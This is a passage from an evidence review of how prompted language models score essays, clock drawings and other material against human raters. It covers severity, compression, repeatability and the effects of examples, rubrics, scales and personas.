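| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.32 | −31.4 |
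| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | −18.4 |

On the Portuguese essays, the average scores of the most lenient and most severe models were 219 points apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays on average slightly more than one standard deviation of the human scores (about 180 points) below the human raters. Yet all the models' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, 0.53, although their average scores differed by 149 points. QWK separates the models somewhat better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a QWK of 0.36 although their average scores differed by 71 points.

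The quality of the website scores is unknown. If the websites' evaluators were generous, every model would look too severe. Such a bias would shift the whole first column but not change the 219-point spread between the models, and Sunkavalli found the same spread and order when measuring from the models' own average. A noisy reference also lowers the correlations. On the English essays, where the reference is better, the best model on each set had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.69 with one trained rater, while the two trained raters correlated at 0.62 to 0.77 with each other. On one set, the best model correlated more strongly with the first rater than the second rater did, at 0.69 against 0.62.

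All eleven models were more severe than the trained raters on all four English sets, by 1% to 42% of the score range. Within a set, the most lenient and most severe models were 15% to 33% of the range apart, while the two trained raters differed by 1% or less. The extremes of eleven raters are usually further apart than two raters are, but the standard deviation of severity was still about 8 to 15 times as large for the models as for the trained raters.

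Differences this large change which essays pass. On the first English set, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, Sunkavalli counted the essays that the second human rater passed and the model failed. These made up 11% to 86% of the whole set, depending on the model, with a median of 66%. Essays that the second rater passed and the first human rater failed made up 4%.

The English severity figures for individual models are less certain than the size of the spread between models. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the models' order of severity hardly changed in Portuguese but changed a lot in English. The spread on the first English set fell from 33% to 26% of the range, which is still wide.

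### Repeated scoring

Sunkavalli measured how stable each model's scores were by comparing the variation between essays with the variation between repeated calls on the same essay. Nine of the twelve models reached the usual reliability standard of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three reached it when two calls were averaged. Much of the remaining variation between calls came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Lowering it to zero made the cheaper models almost perfectly repeatable but changed no model's average score by more than 9 points in 1,000.

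The models were therefore stable already, and more calls could not fix much. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in the Portuguese scores shows how little. It has four parts that make one model's score for an essay differ from the average of all the models:

| Source of the difference | Variance | Does averaging repeated calls remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity of the model | 4,048 | No |
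| Severity on particular essay questions | 245 | No |
| The model's view of particular essays | 3,471 | No |
| Chance differences between calls | 1,877 | Yes |

Even an unlimited number of calls would remove only 1,877 of the 9,641 total, or about a fifth. Repeating calls also wouldn't correct any error in the average of all the models.

The models were less accurate than they were stable. Sunkavalli's benchmark was the root mean squared error between the two trained English raters. The best model's error was larger than this on three of the four sets (0.85 against 0.63, 0.69 against 0.52, and 3.54 against 1.88) and slightly smaller on the fourth (2.63 against 2.74).

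Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, averaged marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They gave more weight to models that had been more accurate on a separate set of assignments. The combined mark was not reliably better than the best single model's at any of the universities. Averaging can cancel out errors that differ between models, but all three marked weak assignments too high and strong ones too low, so the average kept that error.

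### Real and apparent compression

In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, the models averaged 62 points above the human scores in the fifth of essays that humans scored lowest, and 216 points below in the top fifth. The models may be compressing their scores here too, but regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if they weren't.

In an invented example, 300 essays are split evenly among true scores of 2, 3 and 4. Two human raters each give the true score half the time and are otherwise equally likely to score one point too high or too low. The model gives every essay its true score.

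| Rater 1's score | Essays | Model's mean | Rater 2's mean | Model minus rater 1 | Model minus rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 2.33 | 2.33 | +0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 75 | 3.67 | 3.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

This perfect model's scores look badly compressed when compared with rater 1's. Comparing them with rater 2's scores correctly shows no compression, because rater 2's separate mistakes average out within each group.

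The Portuguese essays have only one human score each, so Sunkavalli could run this check only on the English ones. The check gives a slope for each model, from the weakest group of essays to the strongest. A negative slope means the model scores more severely as the essays get better.

The results differed across the four essay sets. On sets 1 and 7, all eleven models had negative slopes, with medians of −0.72 on a 5-point range and −3.28 on a 12-point range. As a control, Sunkavalli put the first rater in the model's place and got positive slopes on both sets, so regression to the mean can't explain the models' negative slopes. Set 2 showed no compression. On set 8, a set of long narratives, the median slope was +2.04 on a 25-point range, so the typical model was relatively harder on weak essays than on strong ones.

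The check removes the effect of human error, but not of the model's own ranking errors. A model that uses the whole scale but ranks essays poorly will give some weak essays high scores, which raises the weak group's average just as compression would. Sets 1 and 7 may therefore show a mixture of the two faults. The result for set 8 is clearer, because its slope is possible only if the model's scores are more spread out than the true scores. Stretching every model's scores would probably help on set 7 and do harm on set 8.

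### Older and newer models on the same essays

*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) had already used two of the audit's English sets to test GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and Llama 2. Both models are now obsolete, but the paper gives means and standard deviations for the models and both human raters, which many later papers don't. These are the figures for set 1, in which 1,783 students wrote about the usefulness of computers and were scored from 1 to 6.

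| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.26 | 4.27 | 1.90 | 3.62 |
| Standard deviation | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Highest score given | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with rater 1 | – | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Both models scored essays lower than the human raters did, ChatGPT by almost half the range of the scale. Their scores also had smaller standard deviations, partly because the human scores contain error. If the two human raters' errors are independent, their correlation of 0.72 implies that the true scores have a standard deviation of about 0.70. Llama 2's 0.66 is not far below that, while ChatGPT's 0.56 is clearly too small. Even so, Llama 2 never gave a 5 or a 6, so the best essays got the same score as many ordinary ones.

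On set 7, where students wrote about patience, the human raters averaged 8.0, while the models averaged 2.1 and 2.7. Llama 2's correlation with the first rater fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The standard deviation of its scores was 2.68, slightly larger than the human raters' 2.42 and 2.52. However, it sometimes returned scores outside the permitted range, including a total of 26.

Newer models were not clearly closer to human severity than models from two years earlier. On set 1, ChatGPT scored below the human raters by 47% of the score range, and Llama 2 by 13%. In Sunkavalli's audit, the eleven newer models scored below the human raters by 9% to 42% of the range on the same set. The samples and prompts differed, so small differences between the older and newer models are not meaningful.

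*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group, tested this more directly. It ran three generations of GPT models and three of Llama models on both ASAP sets and on 1,917 essays by university students learning English. On the ASAP sets, no model had a QWK above 0.30 with either human rater, while the two raters had a QWK of 0.72 with each other. Newer models were not consistently better. On set 1, the Llama models' average error rose from 20% of the score range for Llama 2 to 25% for Llama 3 and 37% for Llama 4. But on the learners' essays, Llama 4 had the highest QWK of all six models.

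Poor ranking explains only part of the models' low agreement with human raters. On set 1, Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.57 with the first rater but a QWK of 0.30. The ratio of QWK to correlation is 0.53, so differences in the mean and spread reduced agreement by almost half from what the model's ranking would have allowed. For Llama 4, with a correlation of 0.47 and a QWK of 0.15, the reduction was about two thirds.

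Mathew and colleagues also conclude that the models compress the scale, because the models tended to score weak essays higher than the human raters did and strong essays lower. But they grouped the essays by one rater's score and then compared the models with that same rater, which makes even a perfect model look compressed. Their conclusion is probably right for the two ASAP sets, where Sunkavalli's check found a negative slope for every model, though they probably overestimate the size of the effect. The learners' essays had only one score each, so nobody can run the check on them.

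### University essays and school exams

Most of the models above were too severe, but ChatGPT was usually too generous in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026). Two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 first-year bioscience essays under four prompting conditions, which gave eight sets of marks. The human mean was 66.1 out of 100, and the ChatGPT means ranged from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher. Seven of the eight were higher, although one of those differences was small enough to be chance.

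In all eight sets, the models' overall marks varied less than the human marks, with standard deviations 1.5 to 4.5 marks smaller. On separate criteria, such as content and organisation, the models' marks had between 28% and 76% of the spread of the human marks. Only one academic marked each essay, so some of the human spread is error. In a simulation by Loukina and colleagues, true scores had 65% of the spread of scores from unreliable raters. A model with 28% of the human spread is therefore almost certainly compressing the marks, but one with 76% may not be.

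The paper's other evidence for compression is weaker. Kay and colleagues estimate that the models would score an essay about 16 marks above a human mark of 50 and about 13 below a human mark of 80. These figures compare the models' scores with the same single human mark used to group the essays. They had also picked the essays by human mark to cover a wide range, which brings in more essays whose marks were unusually low or high partly by mistake.

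The models' marks differed widely from human marks on individual essays, which can't be seen in the overall averages. Their overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it, but varied by only about two marks when a model marked the same essay again.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) found smaller biases for some models on trial exams in Estonia. Two assessors had scored each essay on nine criteria, for a total between 0 and 27. The models scored each criterion in a separate call and wrote an explanation before the score.

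| Model | Grade 9: difference from human mean | Grade 9: average error | Grade 12: difference from human mean | Grade 12: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | +1.73 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | +4.68 | 4.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | – | – |

The paper calls all of these biases relatively small, which is fair for o4-mini and GPT-4o. But GPT-4.1 scored the older students too high by 17% of the scale, which is close to the largest bias on the Portuguese essays. Although o4-mini's mean score was exactly right, its score for a typical essay was off by 2.7 points.

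The most favourable evidence comes from *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026), which used mock versions of the exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each of 32,534 answers. In English, the examiners had a QWK of 0.65 with each other, while the best model's QWK with them averaged 0.75. The best models also agreed with the examiners more than the examiners agreed with each other in science (0.74 against 0.69) and slightly more in maths (0.86 against 0.84).

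All three researchers work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the answers, and the English result is based on eight questions. The comparison also uses the best of several models in each subject. However, two real examiners marked every answer, and the advantage in English was larger than chance would explain. Fox and colleagues found that the models differed in how harshly they marked the English essays, although their errors were of similar size.

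Overall agreement can also be high when the scores at one end of the scale are poor. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) had a version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test and sorted the scores into low, medium and high bands. QWK was 0.702, just above the usual threshold of 0.70, and the model chose the right band for 78% of the essays. But it put 60% of the essays in the medium band, while the official scores put 54% there, and it placed 42% of the essays from the official low band in a higher one. A school that gave extra teaching only to students in the model's low band would miss the students who wrote those essays.

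Results from one institution may not hold at another, even within the same subject. Corsi and colleagues report a best QWK of 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of any single model at Cambridge and the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan. Marks at Manchester Metropolitan were the most spread out of the three, so a narrower range of ability, which can lower QWK, doesn't explain this pattern.

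### What varies from task to task

Results are just as uneven in the wider literature. In Li and colleagues' review of 65 studies, QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with most studies reporting values above 0.30 but many below 0.70. One study alone reported values from 0.03 to 0.59 for different combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Agreement tended to be higher on public datasets like ASAP than on ordinary classroom work, which suggests that published figures overstate the agreement a teacher would get on a new assignment. The review ends in August 2025 and mostly covers GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so it offers little evidence about current models. *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026) compared ten models on two writing tasks and found that some were more accurate and consistent than others, but it does not rank them because the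 sample was small.

Ratings of other material vary in similar ways. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models put 44% to 67% of texts in the middle category for political leaning, compared with 19% for the human labels. When they rated how positive or negative texts were, they came close to the human distribution and used the middle slightly less than people did. The human annotators may have followed different instructions, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the two tasks clearly differ. Models also avoided the end scores when rating clock drawings in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*. In *Rating the Raters*, every model judged comments to be more hateful than the median human rater did.

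The average error can even change direction for the same model.

| Model | Too severe | Too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | English school essays, by 19% of the range | Portuguese practice essays, by 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Estonian grade 9 essays, by 4% | Estonian grade 12 essays, by 6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Bioscience essays with only a rubric, by 4% | The same essays and rubric, one after another in a single chat, by 7% |

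The last row is the most striking because the essays, rubric and human marks were all the same. Claude Haiku 4.5's rank also changed, though it did not switch so clearly between severity and leniency. It was the most severe of eleven models on Sunkavalli's English essays, but one of the three most neutral on the GCSE essays.

Studies regularly find that how a prompted model's scores differ from human scores depends on both the model and the task. Models often, but not always, compress their scores, and some of the published evidence for compression would look the same without it. There is no regular pattern in whether a model's scores are too high or too low on average. A teacher who reads that a model's scores are 10% too low on one exam can't safely add 10% to its scores on another, because those may already be too high.

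## What better prompts repair and what they leave

Rewriting the prompt takes almost no effort, so most people try it before they correct a model's scores or train it. They add scored examples, spell out the rubric, break it into a checklist, change the scale, tell the model that it is an expert, or tell it how often people give each score. Scored examples have worked best in published tests, especially when each includes a written reason for its score. The other changes help on some tasks and hurt on others, and few of the tests show the effects on severity, spread and ranking separately.

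### Scored examples

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, GPT-5 scored clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen older people for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate drawing). The researchers tested three prompts on 597 drawings from a large US survey, choosing about 100 for each score so that the ends of the scale counted as much as the middle.

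| GPT-5's prompt | Average error | Within one point | Human 0s that GPT-5 scored 0 | Human 5s that GPT-5 scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scale only | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| Written scale and 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Written scale, no clinical wording | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The 30 examples, five for each score, helped most at the top of the scale. At the bottom, GPT-5 scored 40 of 97 drawings correctly, up from 34, a difference that could easily be chance. The weak result there matters because the lowest scores are the clearest signs of impairment.

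These errors are weak evidence of compression, because a rater who misjudges a 0 can only score it too high, and one who misjudges a 5 can only score it too low. Comparing GPT-5 with another rater on the same drawings is more informative. The researchers had also trained several image models on human scores. The best, a vision transformer, which analyses an image as a grid of patches, scored 25.6% of the drawings too close to the middle, against 34.0% for GPT-5 without examples. GPT-5's average score also rose less steeply with the human score, but its slope was only 0.049 lower than the transformer's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.096). So GPT-5 compressed the scale slightly more than the transformer did, and with examples its average error came close to the transformer's 0.52. The transformer is not a language model, so these results don't show what fine-tuning GPT-5 would achieve.

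Without examples, GPT-5 gave 5s to 26 drawings that people scored 4 and to 22 that people scored 5. Because it gave 5s about equally often to both groups, it seems not to have been telling them apart. The researchers conclude instead that it can recognize a 5 and is reluctant to give one, but reluctance alone would still leave 5s more common among the better drawings. If GPT-5 wasn't telling the groups apart, stretching its scores would not help, and the examples worked partly by showing it what separates a 4 from a 5.

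The third prompt removed medical language to test whether it makes a model avoid extreme scores. The results got worse, so the medical language probably wasn't causing the problem. But the new prompt also dropped a reference to the survey's own scoring criteria and gave GPT-5 the correct clock time, 11:10, which the original prompt did not mention. Including the time may keep the model from giving a 5 when the hands are slightly off. The test therefore can't show that the medical language itself was useful.

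Examples usually help with written work too. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) added 12 scored essays to a prompt, two for each level, and QWK rose from 0.57 to 0.72. Exact agreement rose much less, from 49% to 54%, so the examples probably reduced large errors more than small ones. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) tried between two and ten examples with GPT-4o, and ten gave the best agreement, overall and on answers of middling quality. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that examples generally helped across ten varied datasets, although the six models it used are now old. In their review of essay scoring, Li and colleagues also note stronger agreement in studies that gave the model both a detailed rubric and sample essays.

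The choice of examples affects how well a model's scores agree with human scores. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of choosing them. Examples of every grade gave QWK values between 0.06 and 0.31, while examples of only the best and worst essays gave 0.22 to 0.50. A wrong score on an example can also distort the model's scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the prompts included a reference answer with a score attached, and changing that score shifted the models' score distributions substantially. Reordering the rubric or relabelling the scores had much less effect, except on one small model. The scores attached to examples are therefore worth checking with extra care before they go into a prompt.

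### Examples with written reasons

The best result from prompting alone comes from Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*. They used one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score narrative writing by students in grades 6, 7 and 8. Each grade had one writing task, scored from 0 to 4, and a sample of 500 responses that preserved the human score distribution.

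Half of the prompts followed evidence-centred design, a method that test developers use to link each score to observable evidence. These prompts stated what the score measures, described the students' task, and told the model to match features of the response to the rubric before scoring it. The version with examples included five sample responses, one at each score, each with a written analysis of the evidence and the reason for its score. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the responses and their scores.

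| Prompt | QWK, grade 6 | QWK, grade 7 | QWK, grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no examples | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary, with examples | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Evidence-centred, no examples | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Evidence-centred, with explained examples | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Evidence-centred, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
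| Two human raters | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Plain examples raised QWK by about 0.07, and the evidence-centred instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.09. Combining them raised it by 0.19 to 0.25, more than the sum of the two. The written reasons are the most likely explanation, since only the combined prompt included them, but Xiong and colleagues did not test them separately.

Comparing QWK with the rank correlation shows roughly what the prompts repaired. The formula for QWK implies that the two should be nearly equal when a model's mean and spread match the human ones. With the ordinary prompt and no examples, QWK at grade 6 was 0.63 and the rank correlation was 0.74. With explained examples, the figures were 0.81 and 0.83 at grade 6, and both were 0.89 at grade 8. So this prompt improved the ranking and removed most of the mismatch in severity and spread.

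Human raters gave 20% of the responses a score of 2, and the model gave that score too often under all six prompts. The prompt with explained examples came closest to the human distribution. With that prompt, the model exactly matched the human scores on 60% to 79% of responses, while the human raters matched each other on about 91%. The test covers only one model and one kind of writing.

Step-by-step reasoning did the most harm. With the ordinary prompt, it led the model to score about 59% of responses as 2. At grade 6, the rank correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.72, so the lower QWK came mostly from this concentration of scores at 2. At grade 7, the ranking also got worse. Calderon and colleagues likewise found no general benefit from asking models to reason first. More reasoning seems to help only after a model has been shown how people apply the scale.

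### Checklists and the RULERS system

A model may interpret the same rubric differently from one essay to the next. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* introduces RULERS, a system that tries to prevent this in three stages.

In the first stage, a language model turns the rubric into a list of traits and 20 checklist items, with rules about what counts as evidence for each item. The researchers then use this list unchanged for every text. In the second stage, the rater marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes the text in support. A program can check that the quotations occur in the text. Each trait's score is the share of the available points that the text earned, converted to the trait's scale. For instance, if the five items for a trait get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the text earns 6 of 10 points, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

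The third stage needs human-scored texts. The researchers use 200 of them to fit a ridge regression, which keeps its weights small to avoid overfitting. It predicts the human score from the trait scores, their squares and products, and other signals such as the rater's uncertainty. Finally, quantile mapping adjusts the predictions so that their distribution follows that of the human scores.

The researchers compared RULERS with four other prompting methods. Direct prompting asks for one overall score. The trait method scores each trait in a separate call and combines the results. The component method first picks out the parts of the text that matter for the rubric, and the checklist method turns the criteria into simple questions. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on school essays (ASAP 2.0), essays by learners of English (DREsS), summaries (SummHF) and short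 descriptions of data (WebNLG).

| Method | School essays | Learners' essays | Summaries | Data descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Trait by trait | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Components | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Checklist | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Direct, with the same fit to 200 human scores | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Checklist, with the same fit | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
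| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The methods in the first four rows use no human scores, and their results are not encouraging. Scoring trait by trait raised QWK by 0.10 on the school essays but made the scores for summaries much worse. The checklist did not improve QWK on the school essays and reduced it by more than half on the learners' essays. Trait-by-trait scoring also beat direct prompting on the school essays with all three other models, though only by 0.01 with Llama 3.1 70B.

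RULERS does far better on both sets of essays, but it was fitted to 200 human scores. When the researchers applied the same fit to direct prompting, its QWK on the school essays rose from 0.46 to 0.54, which closes about a third of the gap to RULERS' 0.71. They attribute the rest of the gap to the locked checklist and the evidence.

The control is useful but not quite fair, because direct prompting gives the regression only one number per text, while RULERS gives it several trait scores. With several scores, the regression can learn from the human scores how much each trait should count. The trait method also produces separate trait scores, but it passed only its combined score to the regression, and its QWK on the school essays fell from 0.56 to 0.50. Fitting the regression to that method's separate trait scores would have shown how much of RULERS' advantage comes from having several numbers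 to weigh.

Removing only the locked rubric from RULERS lowered QWK on the school essays to 0.68. Removing only the evidence also lowered it to 0.68, and removing only the distribution alignment lowered it to 0.66. Each of these drops is smaller than the standard error of the reduced system's score, so the parts' order of importance is uncertain. The effect was clearest on the data descriptions, where removing the alignment lowered QWK from 0.61 to 0.50.

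Even the version without alignment kept the ridge regression, which uses the 200 human scores. The tests therefore don't measure how well the locked checklist works as a prompt alone, and a practitioner with no human scores has no basis for expecting 0.71, or any other figure, from the first two stages. With 50 human scores instead of 200, RULERS still reached 0.69 on the school essays, but only 0.28 on the summaries.

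The same problem affects the plots of score distributions. They show human scores as histograms and each method's scores as density curves, and RULERS follows the human shape most closely in most of them. But its last step fits the scores to a human distribution, while the other methods appear in the plots without any such step. A closer match is what one would expect, whatever the quality of the prompt. (Smoothed curves are also a poor choice for whole-number scores, for the reasons given earlier.)

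Other attempts to divide up the scoring have had modest effects. In *Specialists or Generalists?*, splitting the work among several model instances raised QWK by about 0.03, far less than the gain from 12 examples. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), asking about each criterion separately tended to raise agreement with human raters slightly. *MAGIC* (2025) used separate instances of Gemma 3 12B to score the traits of essays for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. The scores still stayed near the middle, while human raters used the full range.

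### Short and long rubrics

Including the full rubric in a prompt doesn't always help. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave five open models either the full rubric or only the trait names and the scale. They used nearly 40,000 essays from three datasets. ASAP 2.0 has one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE has six trait scores and DREsS has three, all from 1 to 5.

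The full rubric raised QWK for all five models when they gave one overall score. When they scored several traits, it lowered QWK for all five on DREsS, while on ELLIPSE two did worse, two did slightly better and one stayed the same. The table gives more detail for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five.

| Score | QWK, names only | QWK, full rubric | Difference from human mean, names only | Difference from human mean, full rubric | Standard deviation, names only | Standard deviation, full rubric | Standard deviation, human |
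|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.39 | −0.05 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.57 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| ELLIPSE, phraseology | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.74 | −1.07 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.20 | 0.16 | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| DREsS, content | 0.39 | 0.41 | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| DREsS, language | 0.46 | 0.41 | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

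On ASAP 2.0, the rubric removed almost all of the severity and more than half of the gap in spread. Exact agreement also rose from 17% to 47%, but part of that rise is probably due to a change in score format. With the short prompt alone, the average error was 0.73. If every score had been a whole number, the 83% that did not match would each have been off by at least one point, making the average error at least 0.83. The model must therefore often have returned fractional scores, although the short prompt asked for whole numbers.

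On ELLIPSE, the same model's spread shrank for all six traits when it received the full rubric. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits compete with one another and make the model stricter. That may be right, but the datasets also differ in their writers and rubrics, which could also explain the result. Scoring the same essays with one trait per prompt would help show whether the number of traits matters.

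The models scored grammar and conventions most severely. With either prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored both about one point too low on ELLIPSE, whose scale has a range of four points. Kucia and colleagues think human raters forgive small mistakes when the meaning is clear. The prompts also didn't mention that the writers were learning English, which human raters would have known.

Severity of that size is easy to detect. For each combination of model, trait, dataset split and prompt, the researchers added essays five at a time until a 95% interval for the average difference excluded zero. Five essays were usually enough on ELLIPSE. On ASAP 2.0 the median was 10, but one combination needed 1,460. These numbers are somewhat too low, because intervals based on five essays tend to be too narrow and each additional check is another opportunity for the interval to exclude zero by chance. Estimating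 how severe a model is takes more essays than detecting that it is severe.

In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), adding a rubric moved GPT's marks away from the middle, whereas the ELLIPSE rubric had narrowed the spread of marks. The number of answers that GPT placed in the 90% band rose from 319 to 441, and the number in the 0% band rose from 183 to 223.

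Small changes in wording can also matter. Sunkavalli found that rewording an English rubric changed how the models ranked by severity. Rewording a prompt may therefore invalidate a severity correction made for the original wording.

### Scales and personas

Some practitioners ask for a score out of 100, hoping to get finer distinctions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* with six models and twelve graduate students. The models and students all rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and could use fractions on all three. The items came from six collections and included summaries, chatbot answers, moral choices and possibly toxic statements.

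The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. Like QWK, this measure of agreement falls when means or spreads differ. The average differences between human and model scores were 11.1%, 12.2% and 11.5% of the range, respectively, so the choice of scale changed the typical error by about one percentage point.

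The 0–5 scale gave the best agreement on four of the six collections, 0–100 on one, and 0–10 on the chatbot answers. Each collection supplied only 25 items, too few to draw firm conclusions from these differences. The students also gave new ratings on each scale, so some of the change in agreement may come from their ratings and not from the models'. The 0–5 scale is a sensible default when the scale can be chosen freely, but it won't repair a large mismatch between human and model scores.

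A better reason for caution is that models don't simply convert their scores from one scale to another. For summaries and chatbot answers, agreement between the same model's scores on the three scales was well below perfect, averaging 0.74 for chatbot answers. Some of the disagreement is random variation, since the models ran at a temperature of 1. Still, someone who changes the scale should measure the gap again instead of just multiplying the old correction.

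The evidence for personas is weaker. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rated conversations between 21 German medical students and fictional patients. Two experts' ratings averaged 3.19 on a five-point scale. GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.52 with an ordinary prompt and a low temperature, and telling it to act as an expert added another 0.27. GPT-4o averaged between about 3.3 and 3.4 with every prompt, and came closest to the experts without the persona.

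The sample is small and the two experts agreed only moderately with each other, but the result at least shows that an expert persona doesn't reliably make a model as strict as an expert. In the clock study, GPT-5 did worse after the researchers changed its persona from a "neuropsychology expert" to an "image quality assessment expert", but they also changed other parts of the prompt. In Jung and colleagues' data, choosing the larger model mattered more than the persona. Agreement with the experts was below 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini and between 0.41 and 0.57 for GPT-4o.

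### Telling the model how often each score occurs

If a model gives too few top marks, it seems natural to tell it how many to give. The most careful test of this idea so far is by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, from June 2026. They scored 153 psychology essays from three British universities with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and varied three parts of the prompt:

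- the rubric (none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full text)
- the expected marks (nothing, the share of essays in each grade, or the shares with a warning that language models compress scores)
- the scoring method (a direct mark, separate judgements that the model then combines, or a choice of grade band followed by an exact mark)

Combining every option gives 27 prompts per model. The researchers calculated the root mean squared error for each prompt and how much of the variation in this error each part of the prompt explained. Information about expected marks explained 24% for Claude, with a wide 95% interval from 3% to 48%, and had no statistically significant effect for GPT or Gemini. The rubric explained the most for Gemini, at 57%. The scoring method explained the most for GPT, at 35%, and explained 32% for Claude.

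The best and worst combinations show how little carries over from one university to another.

| University | Best combination | Error | Worst combination | Error | Error if every essay gets the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini, full rubric, shares and warning, direct mark | 5.84 | Claude, no rubric, no shares, direct mark | 10.94 | 6.95 |
| B | GPT, full rubric, no shares, grade band first | 9.74 | Gemini, full rubric, shares, direct mark | 13.89 | 11.44 |
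| C | Gemini, no rubric, shares and warning, direct mark | 6.40 | Claude, no rubric, no shares, separate judgements | 10.19 | 7.02 |

At two universities, the best prompt included the expected shares and the warning. At the third, the best prompt left out both, and the worst one stated the shares. The researchers chose each best prompt from 81 combinations and measured its error on the same set of about 50 essays, so its advantage would probably shrink on new ones. Even on those essays, the best prompts reduced the squared error by only 17% to 29% compared with giving every essay the average mark.

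This experiment can't show whether stating the shares in the prompt repairs compression, because compressed marks can have a low average error. Giving everyone the average mark is the most extreme compression possible, yet it has a much lower average error than the worst prompts. The standard deviation of the marks under each prompt would measure compression directly.

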